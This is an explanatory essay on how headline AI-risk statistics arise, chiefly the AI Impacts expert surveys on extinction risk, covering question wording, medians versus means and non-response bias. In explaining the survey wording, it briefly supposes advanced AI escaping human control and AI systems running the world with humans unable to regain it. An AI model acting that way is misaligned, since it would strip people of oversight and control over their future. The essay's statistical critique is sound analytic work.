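# Headline statistics about AI risk: how they are made, how they spread and how far they can be trusted

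## What makes a statistic canonical, and what can go wrong with it

A headline statistic is a single number that people repeat in public debate, usually without the method that produced it. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which range from faulty products and fraud to human extinction, people rely on a few such numbers. The best known is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction, which campaigners cite to argue for slowing or stopping work on the most powerful systems. Several databases publish yearly totals of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone, and people point to rising totals as a sign that regulation has fallen behind. People also use surveys of how many individuals and firms use AI as evidence that the technology is already reshaping the economy or, when the share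 is low, that it is not. Those who regard the boom in AI investment as a bubble often cite the claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots (trial projects inside companies) fail.

Some of these numbers end up in policy documents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for states to halt the race toward AI that outperforms humans, lists a 38 percent version of the researchers' figure alongside the personal estimates of prominent scientists and company heads. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues note in *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024) that US government strategy papers on AI also frequently cite surveys of the general public.

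A statistic is canonical once people repeat it as common knowledge and seldom look up its source. A classic account of how this happens comes from outside AI. *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (Tufte, 2006) reprints in full a 1971 article in which Max Singer debunked the belief that heroin addicts in New York City stole two to five billion dollars' worth of property a year. The usual estimate multiplied 100,000 addicts by a habit of $30 a day to get about $1.1 billion a year, then multiplied that by four because a fence pays only about a quarter of what stolen goods are worth. The research organization RAND and the US Attorney General both used estimates of this sort.

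Singer instead estimated how much all the thieves in the city could have taken. He put shoplifting at one percent of retail sales of $15 billion, or $150 million. Half a million burglaries at $200 each added $100 million, and 800,000 muggings at $100 each added $80 million (the $8 million in the reprint is an error). Even if addicts had committed all of these thefts, the total was about $300 million, roughly a tenth of the accepted number. His inputs were guesses too, but he thought it very unlikely that any was wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of a factor of two would still have left the total far below the accepted number. He concluded that wide use of an estimate by people who ought to know is no evidence that it is even approximately correct.

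### From a measurement to a headline

Most headline statistics go through the same stages. Someone defines what to measure, finds a list of people or cases, collects answers or records from it, and reduces them to a summary figure. A journalist or press officer puts the figure into a sentence, and other people repeat the sentence. A fault at an early stage passes into all the later ones. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults found in 700 claims, posts and articles into six groups: data, analysis, charts, text, reasoning and the audience's interpretation. The collection shows that faults can occur in many places, but it cannot show how common any of them is, because much of it is claims that fact-checkers had already rated false or partly true and material from websites that dispute the scientific consensus.

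Definitions affect statistics more than readers expect. *Citation Statistics* (2009), a critique of the metrics used to judge research, approvingly quotes the sociologist Joel Best's complaint that people treat statistics as "facts that we discover, not numbers we create". One of his examples is a claim by the Children's Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, that yearly gun deaths among children had doubled since 1950. In *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001), Best points out that some of the group's figures on violence included everyone under 25, and that counts of gunshot deaths often include suicides and accidents as well as homicides. These broad definitions aren't dishonest, but a narrower one would give a smaller number, and a newspaper could report either number in the same words.

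When the press turns a survey's summary figure into a sentence, the meaning can change in ways that are easy to miss. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Both the "half" of popular debate and the 38 percent in the treaty proposal come from that range. The first headlines used a different summary of the same answers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. TIME wrote instead that a majority of respondents saw a chance of at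 least 5 percent. TIME's wording separates the share of respondents from the size of the risk, while the headlines reduce a wide spread of answers to one opinion that the whole profession seems to share.

Repetition can do worse damage. An author who meant to repeat the Children's Defense Fund's claim wrote that the number of children "gunned down" had doubled *every year* since 1950. Best calculates that even one such death in 1950 would mean 32,768 in 1965, when the FBI counted 9,960 criminal homicides of adults and children together, and over 35 trillion in 1995. A journal printed the sentence in 1995, and a graduate student copied it into a dissertation prospectus with a careful footnote.

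Other numbers are bad from the start. In the early 1950s a US congressional inquiry, the Kefauver Committee, put the annual take of American gambling at $20 billion. Singer quotes a staff member who explained that one source had told them $12 billion and another $30 billion, and they picked $20 billion as the balance of the two.

### The basic terms

An invented case will serve for all of them. A city wants to know how passengers judge its buses.

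The *sampling frame* is the list from which the city picks people to survey. If it uses the list of season-ticket holders, anyone who stopped taking the bus last year has no chance of being included, however many ticket holders reply. Readers of AI surveys often cannot find out what the frame was. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI. Ten did not report where the participants came from, and the papers that called their samples representative used the word inconsistently.

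The *response rate* is the share of those invited who answered. If the city writes to 1,000 ticket holders, 300 start the form, 240 finish it, and the staff then throw out 40 careless replies, the rate is 30, 24 or 20 percent, depending on whether the city counts forms started, finished or kept. A low rate makes a result wrong only through *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. If passengers who have missed a connection are twice as likely to reply as the rest, the city will overestimate how common missed connections are.

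Some people ignore a survey altogether, which statisticians call unit non-response, and others skip questions or drop out halfway, which is item non-response. Surveyors can see who dropped out and where, but they know very little about people who never open the invitation. At best, they can look up facts about these people, such as sex or country, and compare them with the same facts about those who answered, as AI Impacts did in 2023, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. This comparison can show whether women or Europeans are underrepresented, but it can't directly show whether people unworried about AI are underrepresented.

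A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or the form the answer must take. Suppose a city asks a random half of its passengers how many buses in ten run late, and the other half how many run on time. The two averages should add up to about ten, but they add up to twelve. Randomly splitting the sample like this is the standard way to detect the effect, and AI Impacts does it on several topics.

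The *median* is the middle answer, and the *mean* is the arithmetic average. If five passengers put the usual delay at 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 minutes, the median is 5 minutes, but the estimate of 80 raises the mean to 20. Neither is the correct one, because the median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are, while a few of them can dominate the mean. When people estimate the chance of a catastrophe, many answers lie near zero and a few are very high, so the median and mean can differ widely. On one ESPAI question from 2023, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. IFLScience, a popular science site, reported the 5 percent as the mean.

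Who answers can matter more than the choice of average. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the same question beforehand, the mean was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives several likely reasons for the gap. The audience was a different sort of group and had chosen to come. The wording had also changed a little, people ticked ranges where the researchers had typed numbers, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. Because these differences all occurred together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

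A *denominator* is the total that turns a count into a rate. Complaints to the bus company rise from 100 to 150 in a year while journeys double from one million to two million, so complaints per million journeys fall from 100 to 75. The same correction applies to the original claim about gun deaths. Best notes that the US population grew by about 73 percent over the period, so a doubling of deaths is a rise of only about 16 percent per head. The number of children would be a better denominator than the whole population.

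*Reporting bias* distorts a count when some cases are more likely than others to be recorded, or when the chance of being recorded changes over time. For example, if a city launches a complaints app, complaints about its buses might triple in a month even though the service hasn't changed. News coverage can have a similar effect on people's sense of a trend. *More Damned Lies and Statistics* (Best, 2004) begins a chapter on missing numbers with the television anchor Dan Rather, who announced in March 2001 that school shootings had become an epidemic. A student had killed two others that day, and viewers would have remembered three heavily publicized shootings from 1997 and 1998. Four memorable cases cannot establish a trend without a count, made the same way each year, that includes the cases few people heard about.

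### Four kinds of number

The figures in the AI debate come in four kinds, and each has its own weak points.

The extinction figure is a tally of what people think. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives another, that 59 percent of respondents worldwide thought in 2025 that AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks. The reassuring number needs the same checks as the alarming one, because the sampling frame, non-response and question wording can distort both. Singer's method of checking a number against an outside limit, such as the stock of stolen goods, is little help here because there is no comparable limit on what people may believe.

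A count of reported events, such as a yearly total of AI incidents, is usually not based on a sample. It includes only the cases that somebody noticed and recorded, so the total depends on what the compilers accept as an incident and how hard people are looking. It also usually comes without a denominator, such as the number of users. If incidents doubled while the number of users grew tenfold, there would be fewer incidents per user.

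Surveys of AI use measure behavior, so researchers can in principle check the answers against sales or computer logs. The difficulty is mostly in defining a user. Someone who tried a chatbot once last spring and someone who works with one all day may both count. Firms are harder to classify, because a bank with 50,000 staff may count as a user when only one department uses AI. A survey that gives every firm equal weight also treats that bank the same as a corner shop.

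A failure rate requires a definition of success, a deadline and a full list of attempts. If a cooking school counted every graduate who had not opened a restaurant within a year as a failure, it might report a failure rate of 97 percent, even though many of those graduates cooked very well. A full list of attempts is also hard to compile, because people quietly drop some projects before anyone has called them projects. Many failure rates come from surveys that ask managers whether they think a project failed, so non-response and question wording can bias the results too.

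### Measuring an opinion, and the opinion being right

A survey can measure an opinion accurately even if the opinion is a poor guide to the world. Arguments about AI statistics often confuse these two kinds of reliability. If every bus passenger in a city honestly answered a well-worded question by saying that the buses will be worse next year, the survey would be flawless, but the buses might still improve.

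A reader's comment beneath Tufte's reprint gives a real example from Kendall and Stuart's textbook *The Advanced Theory of Statistics*. Of 24 forecasts of potato yields in England and Wales between 1929 and 1936, one was exactly right and the other 23 were too low. Individual mistakes cancel out in a large group if they are independent and not biased in one direction. These mistakes were all in the same direction, so averaging the forecasts gave a steadier number that was still too low.

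*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, credits surveys of AI researchers with drawing on direct knowledge of technical progress, which is a reason to think that the researchers' opinion may be informed. It also warns that people who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented, so a survey may not capture the opinion of the whole group.

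Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general skill in forecasting, and that their predictions should not count as "a reliable guide to objective truth". The results support this caution. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2060 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. Both surveys may have measured opinion accurately, but the two forecasts cannot both be good.

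AI Impacts gives two reasons for surveying researchers anyway, and the first is stronger. The first is that people had often said nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That is a claim about opinion, so a sound survey can refute it even if every forecast in the survey turns out wrong. The second is that policy rests on guesses about the future in any case, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to decide. This reason holds only if AI researchers guess better than the alternatives, such as practiced forecasters or explicit models. Even a well-run survey of AI researchers cannot establish that, because it would require comparing past forecasts with what happened.

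## The AI Impacts surveys and the 5 and 10 percent extinction figures

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the ESPAI four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The current results are from the 2024 round and came out in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The extinction figures in the treaty proposal and the press headlines are older and come from answers researchers gave in October 2023.

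AI Impacts calls the 2024 round, with 1,580 respondents, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. AI Impacts has made the same claim about the 2023 round, so the wording may be left over from then. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a larger poll by University College London, which surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. The error matters little for the results. If the 1,580 respondents are a random sample, chance alone moves a percentage by about 2.5 points at most in either direction, and another thousand respondents would reduce that only slightly.

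In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. It wrote to everyone from the six venues whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 15 percent took the survey. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool probably explains little of any change between rounds.

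"AI researchers" in these surveys therefore means people who recently published at certain venues. This includes a student with one co-authored paper, but excludes engineers who build AI products and never publish, and scholars who study the social effects of AI but publish elsewhere.

### The questions

Four questions in the 2023 round mention human extinction, and each respondent got two of them, one of which was always the question called here the *five-outcome question*. It begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes. The wording quoted here is from the betting site Manifold, which copied it for a market on the next result, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction"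 from AGI* (2024). The medians here are from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round.

| Outcome | Median in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20 percent |
| On balance good | 25 percent |
| More or less neutral | 20 percent |
| On balance bad | 10 percent |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5 percent |

Each person's five answers add up to 100, but these medians add up to only 80 because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. The column therefore does not describe a typical researcher.

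Respondents also estimate the chance of an extremely bad outcome on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. If a researcher sees an 80 percent chance that HLMI will ever exist and answers 5 percent to this question, the overall chance they give to HLMI arriving and turning out extremely badly is 4 percent.

Near the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of three questions about extinction. All three start with "What probability do you put on", then name a cause, and then continue with "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ as follows:

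- The *any-cause question* gives the cause as "future AI advances" and sets no deadline.
- The *control question* gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also with no deadline.
- The *100-year question* has the same cause as the any-cause question but adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a plague that kills everyone. The any-cause question covers this, but the control question arguably does not, because the system did what its users wanted.

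A computer picked the version at random for each respondent in 2023:

```
All respondents
      |
      v
Five-outcome question
      |
      v
Random assignment to ONE of these:
      |
      +-- about half ------> any-cause question
      |
      +-- about a quarter -> control question
      |
      +-- about a quarter -> 100-year question
```

This design has confused readers. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year question because most weren't asked it, but a reader may conclude that the rest refused. AI Impacts reports that 97 percent of respondents answered the five-outcome question and 95 percent answered whichever extinction question they got. Splitting the sample reveals framing effects and keeps the survey short. Because a computer assigned the questions, each group should resemble the respondents as a whole, apart from chance differences.

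### The medians and the "half"

AI Impacts has kept most questions almost identical since 2016, so readers can compare the rounds. It added the any-cause and control questions in 2022 and the 100-year question in 2023.

| Question | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Share giving at least 10 percent in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 38 percent |
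| Any-cause | not asked | 5 percent | 5 percent | 41 to 50 percent |
| Control | not asked | 10 percent | 10 percent | 51 percent |
| 100-year | not asked | not asked | 5 percent | 41 to 50 percent |

The last column requires some inference. In a passage of the 2023 paper that IFLScience quotes, the researchers give 38 percent for the five-outcome question and a range of 41.2 to 51.4 percent for the other three. The 51.4 percent must belong to the control question, the only one of the three with a median of 10, because no more than half of the answers can be 10 or higher when the median is 5.

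The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction is therefore true only of the control question, which about a quarter of respondents answered. In a group that size, chance alone could move the share about four points either way, so 51 percent is not clearly a majority. The 38 percent in the treaty proposal comes from the five-outcome question, which everyone got. AI Impacts writes that "a third to a half" of participants gave 10 percent or more, which fairly summarizes all four questions.

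Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a higher median than those asked the broader question. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody answered both questions, but the wording evidently affects the answers. This is a reason not to treat 10 percent as a more precise version of 5 percent.

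AI Impacts draws a more modest conclusion, that the median researcher puts the risk at 5 percent or more. It reasons that anyone who sees a 5 percent chance within 100 years, or a 5 percent chance from loss of control, must see at least a 5 percent chance overall. That is true of anyone whose answers are consistent, but the argument is hardly needed here because the median answer to the any-cause question was already 5 percent.

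Between 2022 and 2023, the median on each repeated question stayed the same, even though the number of respondents almost quadrupled and the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Researchers' views on the risk may still have changed, because the median is poor at detecting such changes when many people give the same round numbers. AI Impacts mentions that when it combines the three extinction questions, the answer at the 45th percentile is also 5 percent, so there is a block of identical answers just below the middle. Some researchers could have moved from 1 to 3 percent, or from 20 to 40, and the median would still be 5.

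Zhang and colleagues followed up the 2016 survey in 2019 and found a lower median, 2 percent, for an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded or altered many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Researchers may have worried less in 2019 than in 2016 and 2022, or the new wording may have lowered their answers. The wording seems the likelier cause, since the ESPAI found 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, but settling the matter would take a survey that gave each version to a random half of the same sample. Until then, the 2 percent result is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a constant of expert opinion.

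In 2023, Grace and colleagues found from the five-outcome question that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Campaigners who cite researchers' fears and companies that cite their optimism may therefore be talking about the same people. The London poll also found more optimism than pessimism. According to Tech Brew, 54 percent of the poll's respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, and 9 percent said the opposite.

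### One set of answers, several headlines

The 2023 median of 5 percent and mean of 16.2 percent both come from the same 1,321 answers to the any-cause question. A smaller, invented set shows how that is possible. Suppose ten researchers answer the question, and their answers in percent are:

0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45, 70

The two answers in the middle are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2 percent. Four of the ten researchers answered 10 or more, so 40 percent of them see at least a 10 percent chance.

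All of these headlines would be accurate:

- The median researcher sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.
- Researchers put the chance at 16 percent on average.
- Four in ten researchers see at least a 10 percent chance.
- Most researchers put the chance at 5 percent or less.

The last statement sounds reassuring, and six of the ten answers support it. It would be just as accurate to write that seven in ten see a chance of *at least* 5 percent, because the three people who answered exactly 5 count toward both.

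The answers of 45 and 70 make up 115 of the 162 points. Without them, the mean of the remaining eight is just under 6. No one in the group thinks the chance is about 16 percent (the closest answer is 20), though a reader who hears "the average researcher says 16 percent" will probably imagine someone who does.

Small answers, by contrast, have little effect on the mean. A researcher who types 0 or 1 may mean one in a million, and AI Impacts accepts that some probably do. If the 0 and both 1s in the example became one in a million, the median would still be 5 and the mean would fall only from 16.2 to 16.0. A reader can't learn from either number whether the least worried researchers think the risk is small or practically nonexistent.

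The example also shows why "median 5 percent" and "half say at least 10 percent" do not quite describe the same set of answers. If one person who answered 5 had answered 10 instead, half of the group would be at 10 or above, but the median would be 7.5. If a second person had done the same, the median would be 10. On the real questions, a few different answers near the middle could likewise move the headline figure from 5 to 10 percent, even though most people's answers had stayed the same.

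The real answers vary about as widely as the invented ones. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compares the researchers' answers with those of AI systems and reports that the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Any single summary figure hides this disagreement. AI Impacts lists the disagreement as a weakness of the survey, because when predictions differ this much, most of them must be far from correct. It adds that the group's combined judgment could still be good. That is possible, but the spread gives no reason to expect it.

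For a short report, the best choice is probably the median together with the share of respondents above a stated threshold. The mean gives every respondent's probability equal weight in a combined forecast, including answers of around 70 percent, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention might want that. The problem in practice is that people choose whichever number suits them and call it "what AI researchers think".

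### What the catastrophe includes

Many headlines shorten "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" to "extinction". The full phrase also covers, for example, a future in which people survive but AI systems run the world and humans can never take back control. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people remain alive.

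The outcome has to be permanent as well as severe, so a war that killed a billion people would not count if humanity later recovered. The question doesn't specify whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship, set up by a small group using AI, would count. Some respondents would say that humanity had lost its power, and others would say that a few humans still held it.

The five-outcome question is looser still, because it mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A respondent could also put the billion deaths, the dictatorship or centuries of mass poverty in that category. The share who gave at least 10 percent was lower than on any of the extinction questions, although such a broad category would naturally be expected to draw higher answers. One possible reason is that respondents had to split a total of 100 among five outcomes, whereas the extinction questions asked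 for only one number. The assumption about HLMI or the place of the questions in the survey could also explain the difference.

AI Impacts concedes that it does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and in its experience AI researchers often express more concern about other issues. It also accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

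The best-known number in the debate covers both human extinction and a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A researcher who answers 5 percent may mean 5 percent for extinction, or 1 percent for extinction and 4 percent for permanent loss of control. The survey records both as the same answer. A separate question about the death of every human being would distinguish them. A newspaper that writes "5 percent chance of extinction" claims more than the respondents said. Adding "or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power" would make the claim accurate.

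Shortening the phrase can also make the results sound too comforting. If a researcher gives a 5 percent chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, the other 95 percent covers good outcomes but also wars, lasting unemployment and every other harm from which humanity could eventually recover. In the 2016 round, the median for an impact that was "on balance bad" was 10 percent, twice the median for an extremely bad one.

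## Whether the researchers who answer represent those who do not

The percentages in the AI Impacts surveys describe the people who chose to answer. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the survey, 2,778 answered at least one question and 2,650 finished. The response rate is therefore 18, 15 or 14 percent, depending on which group counts as having responded, and AI Impacts uses the 15 percent figure. In each case, more than four in five of the invited researchers gave no opinion.

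Critics suspect that the researchers who did not answer are less worried about AI than those who did. Researchers who fear a catastrophe have more reason to spend a quarter of an hour on questions about the future of AI than those who find such fears silly. But enthusiasts for AI also have a reason to answer, so the respondents could instead be less worried than the researchers who did not answer.

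### How large the error could be

Suppose that 40 percent of respondents, close to the 38 percent from the five-outcome question, give at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose also that these worried researchers are three times as likely to answer the survey as the rest. If the overall response rate is 15 percent, then 33 percent of the worried researchers and 11 percent of the others answer.

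Suppose 400 of a survey's 1,000 respondents are worried about AI risk, and 33 percent of worried researchers responded but 11 percent of the others did. The full group would then contain about 1,212 worried researchers and 5,455 others. The true share of worried researchers would be about 18 percent, less than half the 40 percent in the survey.

The general formula, where *s* is the share among respondents and people with the view are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, is:

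```
true share = s / (s + k × (1 − s))
```

The table applies it to three results from 2023 (the first one rounded up to 40).

| Result among respondents | True share if k = 1.5 | If k = 2 | If k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent give at least a 10 percent chance (five-outcome question) | 31 percent | 25 percent | 18 percent |
| 51 percent give at least a 10 percent chance (control question) | 41 percent | 34 percent | 26 percent |
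| 58 percent give at least a 5 percent chance (five-outcome question) | 48 percent | 41 percent | 31 percent |

The median of 5 percent depends on more than half of respondents answering 5 or higher, and 58 percent did. If those people were 1.4 times as likely as the others to take the survey, they would make up only half of the field, and any stronger imbalance would push the true median below 5. A mild difference in willingness to respond among ordinary researchers would therefore be enough to lower the median, even if AI Impacts is right that it is "highly implausible" that researchers strongly motivated by the risk produced it.

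Nobody has measured *k*. The largest differences in response rate that Grace and colleagues could measure, by employer and by sex, were factors of around 1.5 or 1.6. The invitation did not mention risk, so views about risk probably did not matter much more than that. Correcting for a factor of 1.5 would lower the 40 percent to 31 percent if worried researchers were more likely to answer, or raise it to 50 percent if they were less likely.

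A second calculation requires no assumption about the people who did not answer. If 15 percent respond and half of them hold a view, then 7.5 percent of the population is known to hold it. The other 85 percent might all reject it or all share it, so the true share could be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. Sending ten times as many invitations would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same. With a response rate of 60 percent, which some medical journals ask for, the range would still be 30 to 70 percent.

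The lower end of the range is useful, although the range taken alone makes almost every voluntary survey look worthless. In 2023 about 1,050 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is nearly 6 percent of everyone with a working address, whatever the others think. That is enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, but far from enough to show that half of them do.

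### What the AI Impacts checks can detect

AI Impacts says worried respondents have "probably not" inflated its results, arguing in part that a 15 percent response rate is normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in those surveys was 26 percent, but the analysis predicts only about 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts puts the University College London poll's rate at 4 percent. These comparisons show that AI Impacts collected answers competently, but not that the answers are representative, since other surveys may be biased too.

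The rest of the case consists of specific precautions and checks, and they cover different moments at which a researcher could drop out.

In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished the survey, so hardly anyone can have quit in protest at the extinction questions near the end. The evidence from 2022 is weaker, because only 536 of 738 respondents (73 percent) finished. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey that pays $50 also has a good reason to finish it, however silly the last question seems. AI Impacts is therefore wrong to argue that if the subject put off unconcerned people, more of them would have quit on reaching it.

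Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them would have put the risk below 10 percent, the share putting it at 10 percent or higher on the five-outcome question would fall only from 38 to 32 percent.

The problem lies with the roughly 15,200 people who ignored the email and never opened the survey. Many of them may never have read the invitation, in which case their opinions had no influence on whether they took part. To discourage those who did read it from refusing because of their opinions, AI Impacts described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". However, the emails also named some of the organizers and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of press, so the vague wording could not hide the subject from researchers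 who remembered the coverage.

AI Impacts has some evidence that its name makes little difference to the response rate. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various logos and affiliations, including Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute (which studied threats to human survival), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which has long warned about AI) and AI Impacts, as well as some with none. Every combination of logos she tried had a response rate of 8 or 9 percent. The results for affiliations varied more. Invitations that named only Oxford did especially well, and those that named Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace regards this difference as noise, though a critic could take it as a sign that a link to existential risk puts people off. She says this was not a careful experiment. She used tiny batches and changed other parts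 of the email along the way.

Even a careful version of this test could not have ruled out bias, because it measured only the response rate. If a logo attracted 50 worried researchers and repelled 50 unworried ones, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would be biased. To detect this, AI Impacts would have to compare the answers given under each logo. A better argument against such bias is that the 2016 survey, conducted when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, also gave a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome.

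Payment and reminders help by bringing in people who don't care about the subject. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone and sent at least four reminders. In 2022 reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8 or 9 percent to about 17. These measures probably reduce the bias, but we can't tell from them how much is left. Comparing early and late respondents would give a hint, because someone who needed four reminders is probably more like the people who never answered.

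Grace and colleagues used public information to compare the backgrounds of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invited person, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

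Most of these gaps have little effect on the risk figures. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median on the extinction questions, 5 percent. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they are only about a tenth of the field. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, so a fuller response from them would raise the overall result. A fuller response from experienced researchers might lower it. Among people with five or more years in their field, 54 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 48 percent of those with twenty or more. The share was also lower among people with at least 10,000 citations (56 percent) than among those with at least 100 (62 percent), although the figure for all respondents, 58 percent, lies in between.

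Like any comparison of public records, this check can detect whether researchers' opinions affected who declined to answer only if those opinions correlate with sex, employer or region.

The most persuasive check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal". The median answer to the extinction questions was 9 percent among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, but 5 percent among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, so campaigners probably don't account for the 5 percent median.

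Missing skeptics are still a problem, because a researcher who finds the subject absurd may both give it little thought and delete the survey email. The respondents who had thought little about the subject would then not be representative of all researchers who had thought little about it.

The paper also contains a starker comparison that readers should not rely on. In it, 34 percent of those who had thought little and 71 percent of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. The 71 percent is probably an error. If it were right, that group's median would be above 10 percent, but the paper puts it at 5. The two groups would also account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,050 respondents who gave 10 percent or more, leaving almost none among the thousand people in between.

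### People who refused

Some researchers have refused to take part because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built. He added that this was "as in previous years", so he already knew the survey, and a vague invitation can do little to stop someone like him from declining because of his views.

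Researchers don't always ignore the survey in protest, and some of its critics answer it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam thinks the survey encourages baseless speculation about extinction, but he took part and later regretted it.

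In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link where they could quickly say why they were not taking part in its survey. It had invited tens of thousands, and 12 replied through the link. Two said their motives included preventing the effects they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. From this, AI Impacts suggests that opinion might explain about 10 percent of non-responses, and that the effect would be small.

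If 10 percent of non-respondents were skeptics who would all have answered below 5 percent, and the others resembled the respondents, the share giving at least a 5 percent chance would fall from 58 percent to 53, and the median would still be 5 percent. If skeptics were 20 percent of non-respondents, the share would fall to 48 percent and the median would fall below 5 percent. Twelve volunteers are too few to establish whether skeptics make up 10 or 20 percent of non-respondents. AI Impacts also notes that "no time" can hide an opinion, since the same person might have found time for a subject that worried them.

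Müller and Bostrom faced the same objection to an older survey and tried to test it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports on the questionnaire, which they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. In the invitation, they urged even people who thought the exercise misguided to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at a conference Müller organized, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

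The four groups responded at very different rates, and the keener ones were more worried:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65 percent | 24 percent |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49 percent | 18 percent |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 percent | 8 percent |
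| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10 percent | 6 percent |

The published mean for all respondents is 18 percent. Weighting each group by the number of people on its list, instead of the number who replied, lowers the mean to about 12 percent. Differences in response rates between groups therefore raised the headline figure by half. The weighting does not correct for uneven response within each group.

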